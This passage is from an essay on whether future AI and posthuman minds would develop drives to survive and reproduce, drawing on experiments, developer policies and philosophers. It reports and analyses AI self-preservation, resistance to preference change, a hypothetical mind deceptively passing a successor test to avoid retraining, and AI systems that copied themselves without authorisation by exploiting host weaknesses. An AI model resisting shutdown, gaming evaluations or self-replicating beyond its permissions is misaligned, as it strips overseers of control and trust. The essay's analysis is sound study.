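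*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested whether language models with at most about 1.2 million parameters could evolve in this way. Each model produced a text that was both the program for training its offspring and the text the offspring learned to repeat. In the first lineage, about 70% of the offspring texts were exact copies, and every copying error was fatal. Hintze then added comments that the program ignored. An error in a comment did no harm, and all 20 offspring of the model carrying the error inherited it. Later experiments showed that selection could improve such models and adapt them to narrow tasks. In one case, selection produced a type that needed few resources but could not reproduce, and it drove its own population extinct.

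Large models are much harder to evolve. Training an offspring from scratch takes a lot of computing and loses much of what the parent knows. Copying a model's weights takes little computing, but Hintze points out that exact copies provide no new variation. Selection could still favour whichever existing models copied themselves most often, but models would have to alter their copies to keep producing new types, perhaps by training each one on slightly different text. Hintze did not test this method, which would let offspring inherit what their parents had learned.

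### Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

Selection might instead act on people and AI together. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) suggest that growing dependence could eventually join humans and AI, much as two microbes joined to form the first complex cell. According to heise online's *Research*, they point out that AI already influences whom people choose as partners.

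That influence alone would not make a new individual. If a dating app brings two people together, their children inherit the parents' genes but not the app. *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, explains that to become one, combinations of humans and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation. This might happen if each family had its own AI, which helped raise the children and then went with them to their new homes. Families whose AI helped them have more children would spread both their genes and their AI.

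Millions of unrelated people now use the same few models, and a company can replace a model for all of them overnight, so selection on families would have little effect on AI. If it ever did have an effect, an AI would multiply only when its family did, and so would not need a separate drive to reproduce. An AI that tried to spread by itself at its family's expense would leave fewer copies within families.

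### What developers select for

Developers have begun to say how their models should respond to shutdown and replacement. Hao and Ho report that OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids them to pursue self-preservation, avoid shutdown or accumulate resources as ends in themselves. Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 also covers survival as a means to other goals. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

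Anthropic has also tried to make retirement less of a loss for its models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. These terms would suit a model that identified with its weights, but not one that identified with its running process. Hao and Ho note that Anthropic describes Claude as a character produced by an underlying network, but that it leaves open how the two are related.

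These documents show what developers want, which is useful evidence about the direction of selection, but they don't show what the models have learned. Still, the wide range of results in Migliarini and colleagues' test suggests that developers' choices matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the version of Grok 4 tested were near opposite ends of the range, although they had similar scores on a test of advanced science questions (83.4% and 85.7%).

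### Evidence about more capable minds

Trends among present models are mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent preferences and were less willing to have them changed. But in the simulated world, some of the larger models walked into poison more reliably than the smaller ones. Migliarini and colleagues found high self-preservation rates among both weak and strong models, and lower rates in models that reasoned for longer. These results are compatible because the tests measured different things. A mind could be strongly attached to its goals but indifferent to its own survival, as the forest's guardian would be if it had a trustworthy successor.

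Even a clear trend in behaviour would not show whether survival was a final goal. Agents that want survival as an end and agents that want it only as a means can behave alike, so *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes looking for a difference in their internal states. The method identified every agent correctly, but the researchers tested it on simple grid-world agents whose goals they already knew. We do not know in advance what goals a language model has, if any, so checking the method's answers would be much harder.

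Experimenters could also offer an agent a better successor with the same goals. If the agent wants survival only as a means to those goals, it should accept. But a far more capable mind might recognise the offer as a test and accept to avoid being retrained. Present models are useful subjects partly because many still answer differently when a prompt changes their role. A mind that had learned to give the same reassuring answer in every role would pass the test even if it valued survival for its own sake.

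## How far can present-day drives be projected onto future minds?

Forecasters can't experiment on minds that don't exist yet, so they have to reason from how such minds might arise. Bostrom gives three grounds for predicting what a superintelligent mind would want: its designers' intentions, the motives of its human template (if it has one), and what it would need for almost any goal.

### Designers, templates and useful means

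If designers can reliably build a mind that keeps the goals they choose, we can predict its goals from what they want. At present this counts against survival as a goal, since OpenAI forbids its models to pursue self-preservation as an end in itself and Microsoft plans to make its models accept shutdown. But other designers could choose to make survival a goal, as Man and Damasio would for their robots. The prediction also becomes less reliable when minds design other minds. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing on its goals intact, the original goals have about a 60% chance of lasting ten generations and an 8% chance of lasting fifty.

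A mind whose design went wrong would not necessarily have human drives. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI that wants only to count grains of sand than one with anything like human values.

The best reason to expect a posthuman mind to value survival for its own sake is that it was copied from a human, since an accurate emulation of someone who fears death starts out with the same fear. This is a weaker reason to expect a drive to reproduce. People mostly want sex, love and children, not as many descendants as possible, and someone who longs for a baby might have no desire for a thousand copies of themselves. The people copied may also be atypical. If employers copy a few unusual volunteers billions of times, we can infer little about what most emulations want from what most humans want.

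Language models have no single template, and it is unclear how much they inherit from the people who wrote their training text. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith considers the worry that AIs built by present methods will be too alien to be safe. The more alien they are, the less we can predict about them from human motives, including the fear of death.

Bostrom's remaining argument is that survival would help with almost any goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Bostrom thinks predictions based on this argument become more useful as minds become more intelligent, because an intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. But they concern survival only as a means to other goals, so a robot that could send another robot for the coffee would have less reason to preserve itself. The philosopher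 Maarten Boudry objects in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

None of these grounds makes reproduction a likely final goal, unless a designer or a human template happens to supply it.

### The monster and the torn dress

Covers of early science fiction magazines often showed an alien monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky uses these covers in Read the Sequences' *Mind Projection Fallacy* to illustrate how people attribute their own desires to other minds without noticing. An alien with a different body and evolutionary history would be very unlikely to find a woman attractive, but the artist probably never considered this. The artist saw attractiveness as a property of the woman, like her height, so it seemed natural that the monster would want her. The physicist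 E. T. Jaynes called this kind of error the mind projection fallacy.

We can make the same mistake about death. Engineers deleting a mind seems bad in itself to us, so we may conclude that the mind would want to prevent it, without asking where that desire would have come from. Sometimes such a desire has a good explanation. An alien that had evolved would probably avoid injury, because injured ancestors would have left fewer offspring on almost any planet, but nothing in its history would explain an attraction to human women.

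Bostrom suggests that we also misjudge how much minds can vary. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had almost identical brains, but they seem vastly different to us because we compare them only with other humans. A forecaster who has considered cowards, daredevils, devoted parents and contented hermits has covered only a small cluster of the possible minds, though it may seem like most of them.

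In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that many forecasts about AI go wrong because we use "goal" for two different things. Evolved creatures have drives that persist in every situation, along with a sense of self and a deep impulse to preserve it, while programs have narrow targets that depend on context and involve no self. Boudry adds that engineers increasingly build AI systems out of many specialised models that start up for a single task and then stop, so there may be no lasting entity to have drives. One reader replied that AI agents already pursue goals, that the length of the tasks they can handle doubles about every seven months, and that agents whose goals stay stable over long periods will probably arrive soon.

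Boudry is right that skill alone does not bring a fear of death. But a mind without that fear could still resist shutdown if it planned far enough ahead to see that its task would be left unfinished. Nor does the fact that chatbots wait passively for instructions mean that all future AI will. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against picturing AI as either a person or an ordinary machine. They expect it to work in some new way, and to be more likely to harm people through indifference than hatred.

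### Selves that change size

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) thought that greater-than-human intelligence would probably arrive between 2005 and 2030, and that our ways of predicting the future would then stop working. He wrote that science fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He thought most speculation pictured something like a human mind running very fast, and asked whether a dog's mind, running at high speed, would reach a single human insight in a thousand years.

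Vinge expected the more deeply superhuman minds to communicate so quickly that they could copy and merge pieces of themselves, so that a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. Suppose such a mind absorbs forty others to design a bridge, then releases them an hour later and keeps some of their memories. Before we could ask whether it wanted to survive, we would have to decide whether "it" meant the original mind, the merged group of forty-one or whatever was left afterwards.

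Even for a mind that never merged, the wish to go on living could conflict with the wish to remain the same person. Vinge thought that a mind whose capacity stayed the same would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. To avoid this it would have to grow, and eventually it might feel little kinship with the mind it once was.

Vinge expected competition to drive the technology forward even if every government feared it, because anyone who gave up an advance would leave it to somebody else. He also thought that humans had evolved to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced human.

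Roden makes a more precise case for uncertainty. He treats humanity as a network that includes people, institutions, domesticated animals and toothbrushes. Part of this network becomes posthuman when technical changes let it leave and keep functioning and replicating on its own. Roden thinks the important features of such a break would probably be "diachronically emergent", meaning that nobody could predict them from the starting conditions without letting the process run. After seeing one break, we might be able to predict others like it.

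Roden imagines posthumans that think together in a rich medium other than language. A desire to survive has a content that a sentence can express, namely that one goes on existing. These posthumans might have no desires of that form, so it could be misleading to say either that they wanted to survive or that they didn't. He also considers minds with no sense of self, which might not experience themselves as having a life that could go well or badly.

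Roden, in *Posthuman Life*, accuses the debate about human enhancement of projecting "a human face onto an empty screen". According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he finds no in-principle or empirical limit on how strange posthuman experience could be. But he doesn't think posthumans must remain unintelligible once they exist. Some minds might think both in sentences and in the posthumans' new medium, and could interpret between the two.

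By Roden's definition, the first posthumans could survive and reproduce without human help, though they might not want to do either. If they did reproduce, and their offspring inherited differences that affected further reproduction, selection could begin before anyone understood what they wanted.

### What happens when constraints disappear

The idea that each mind is a separate individual may depend on present technology. Sotala argues in *Technology will destroy human nature* that organisms adapt to constraints and, when those constraints disappear, tend to lose adaptations that take resources to maintain. Fish that live in dark caves, for example, lose their sight within a few thousand years.

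Sotala's most extreme example is Spiegelman's RNA, which came from a virus and originally had 4,500 bases, the units of its genetic sequence. In a dish that supplied all the raw materials for copying, it no longer needed to make a protein coat or do anything else except replicate. After 74 generations, it had shrunk to 220 bases.

People are separate individuals partly because we cannot connect our brains directly. Sotala thinks that groups able to share thoughts and memories might coordinate much better than traditional humans and eventually stop being distinct persons. We also can't easily change our desires. If we could, someone might make themselves slightly happier after a bad day, like the result, and repeat the change until they did nothing but enjoy permanent bliss, apart perhaps from the minimum needed to stay alive.

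If Sotala is right, there might be no individuals in the far future, so we should be wary of projecting the individual's will to live that far. His argument gives us no similar reason to doubt that replication will continue. Spiegelman's RNA lost almost everything except its ability to replicate, which improved.

But a trait can outlast a constraint, because selection removes it only if its drawbacks outweigh its remaining uses. One reader compared the RNA to programs in Tierra, a simulated world where a carefully written replicator also shrank quickly, and pointed out that the programs had nothing to do except reproduce. Posthuman minds would probably also have to solve problems and obtain hardware. Separate minds might sometimes do this better because they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Sotala expects human nature to vanish eventually and doubts that a singleton could save it,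 but the examples of RNA and cave fish don't show that its loss is inevitable.

### Could our descendants escape our drives?

In 2010, the researcher Suzanne Gildert raised almost the opposite worry. As Lifeboat Foundation's *The Darwin Escape* (2011) describes it, natural selection may have fitted our drives so tightly to survival that any significant change would be dangerous. Someone who altered their brain's reward system might stimulate it directly and neglect everything else, which is known as wireheading. Even someone who left it alone might realise that their drives served only genetic survival, decide that nothing was worth doing, and die. The human mind would then be in a "catchment area" that its descendants could not safely leave.

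In *Embracing competitive developments*, Koene (2011) argues that this danger extends to other minds. In a world of constant competition, he says, a thinking being needs above all a consistent reward system directed at survival. Without one it may become passive, kill itself or lose to rivals that have one. He suggests that truly general superintelligent AI may be impossible for this reason. For humans, he proposes keeping survival as the goal but applying it to the patterns that make up a person's mind instead of to genes. Uploading would give researchers access to every operation of that mind, so they could change its rewards gradually and check that it still looked after itself.

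*The Darwin Escape* replies that natural selection does not produce perfect designs, so we have no strong reason to think that humans are in a delicately balanced state. People's behaviour varies widely, and most of them survive, including many who take up extreme sports. The essay compares possible minds to a landscape in which height represents fitness for survival. One wrong step might be fatal if the landscape resembles the Himalayas, but many steps would be safe if it consists of rolling hills or a high plateau.

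Nobody knows which picture is right, but our distant ancestors had different brains and somewhat different drives, and their descendants survived the changes that led to us. Experimenters could look for further changes that a mind can survive. If only one change in a hundred were safe, 300 independent attempts would still have a 95% chance of finding at least one. (They would also produce almost 300 damaged minds.)

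This is a good answer to the claim that our drives cannot change. It does not show that our descendants could do without drives that keep them alive, because only the minds that survived the experiments would remain. But Koene's claim about all thinking beings overlooks minds that somebody else maintains. If its owners found it useful, the mind that calculates pi could last for centuries without caring about its own existence. The prediction of despair may also be a projection, since a mind would be troubled by the lack of a higher purpose only if it wanted one.

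### Would a wise mind outgrow its drives?

Some people make the opposite error and assume that a sufficiently intelligent or wise mind would leave its old drives behind. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists similar arguments for expecting AI to have good values. According to these arguments, an AI would value novelty because a mind that refused to explore couldn't learn, beauty because mathematicians use their sense of beauty to make discoveries, and fairness because cheats get a bad reputation and lose opportunities to trade.

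These arguments go from what a mind would find useful to what it would value for its own sake. As with survival, that step needs a further reason. A mind could explore only when it expected to learn something useful.

If almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, a very intelligent mind could keep an ancient fear of death. It might even use its intelligence to protect that fear from change, as it might any other final goal.

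Understanding a drive doesn't usually remove it, either. Parents who learn how evolution produced parental love generally go on loving their children. The uploaded mathematician might delete the fear of death because it was unpleasant or got in the way of work, but that choice would depend on the mathematician's other desires, and a more intelligent upload with different desires might never make it.

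### Predicting populations instead of minds

Selection lets us make some predictions about minds without knowing how they think. Someone studying the first mammals could not have predicted the songs of whales, but could have safely predicted that any lineage that kept losing more members than it gained would disappear. Boudry points out in Quillette that selection works "in silico just as well as in carbon". The prediction that minds which last and multiply will become more common could therefore hold even for minds as strange as those Vinge and Roden describe. But it holds only under certain conditions, any of which could fail.

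Selection among minds requires a population of them, which a single merged mind or an effective singleton might not provide. If minds constantly merged and changed size, we might be unable to tell parents from offspring. Selection could then act on the pieces that minds copied from one another. A useful skill might spread through thousands of minds and persist for a long time, even if each of those minds lasted no more than a day.

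The population also needs differences that offspring inherit. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses multiply without any source of new variation, which makes them at best a marginal case of natural selection. Copies of posthuman minds might be equally exact. If a mind took a trillion bits to store and copying got one bit in 10¹⁵ wrong, about 999 copies in every thousand would be perfect, even before anyone checked them. New variation would then have to come mainly from experience or deliberate redesign. If minds also shared every improvement with their rivals, no lineage would keep an advantage for long.

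Selection favours a drive to survive only if that drive helps minds to last or multiply. The drive might make little difference if success depended mostly on luck, and it could be a disadvantage if breeders preferred docile minds. If AI escaped from human breeders, it would not necessarily return to blind selection, because, as Boudry and Friederich point out, intelligent systems might plan their own evolution. Such systems could, for example, choose successors for their skill at calculating pi and reject any that seemed too strongly driven to survive.

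If each of four conditions has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 41%: a lasting population, inherited differences, success that depends on those differences, and freedom from such breeders. Even if all four held, the drive to survive would have to be one of the traits that helped minds succeed.

Biologists and philosophers disagree about how soon AI might meet these conditions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeding AI can go wrong even while humans control it. Developers can judge a complex AI only by how it behaves, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Some AI systems have also copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others have done so without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the machines they ran on. Müller and colleagues warn that such copying could allow AI to evolve outside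 human control, though they do not think evolution produced these abilities.

Boudry replies that dog breeders also worked for thousands of years without understanding what happened inside their animals, though he admits that this carries some risk. He accepts that AI evolving in the wild could acquire an instinct for self-preservation, but thinks it might take millions of rounds of reproduction and selection. A million rounds would take about 2,700 years at one a day, and less than two years at one a minute.

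In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose measuring how close AI systems are to being able to evolve. They want assessors to examine the whole system in which a model operates, not just the model's abilities. An assessor could check whether a system copies itself, whether the copies differ and whether their differences persist, without needing to know its goals.
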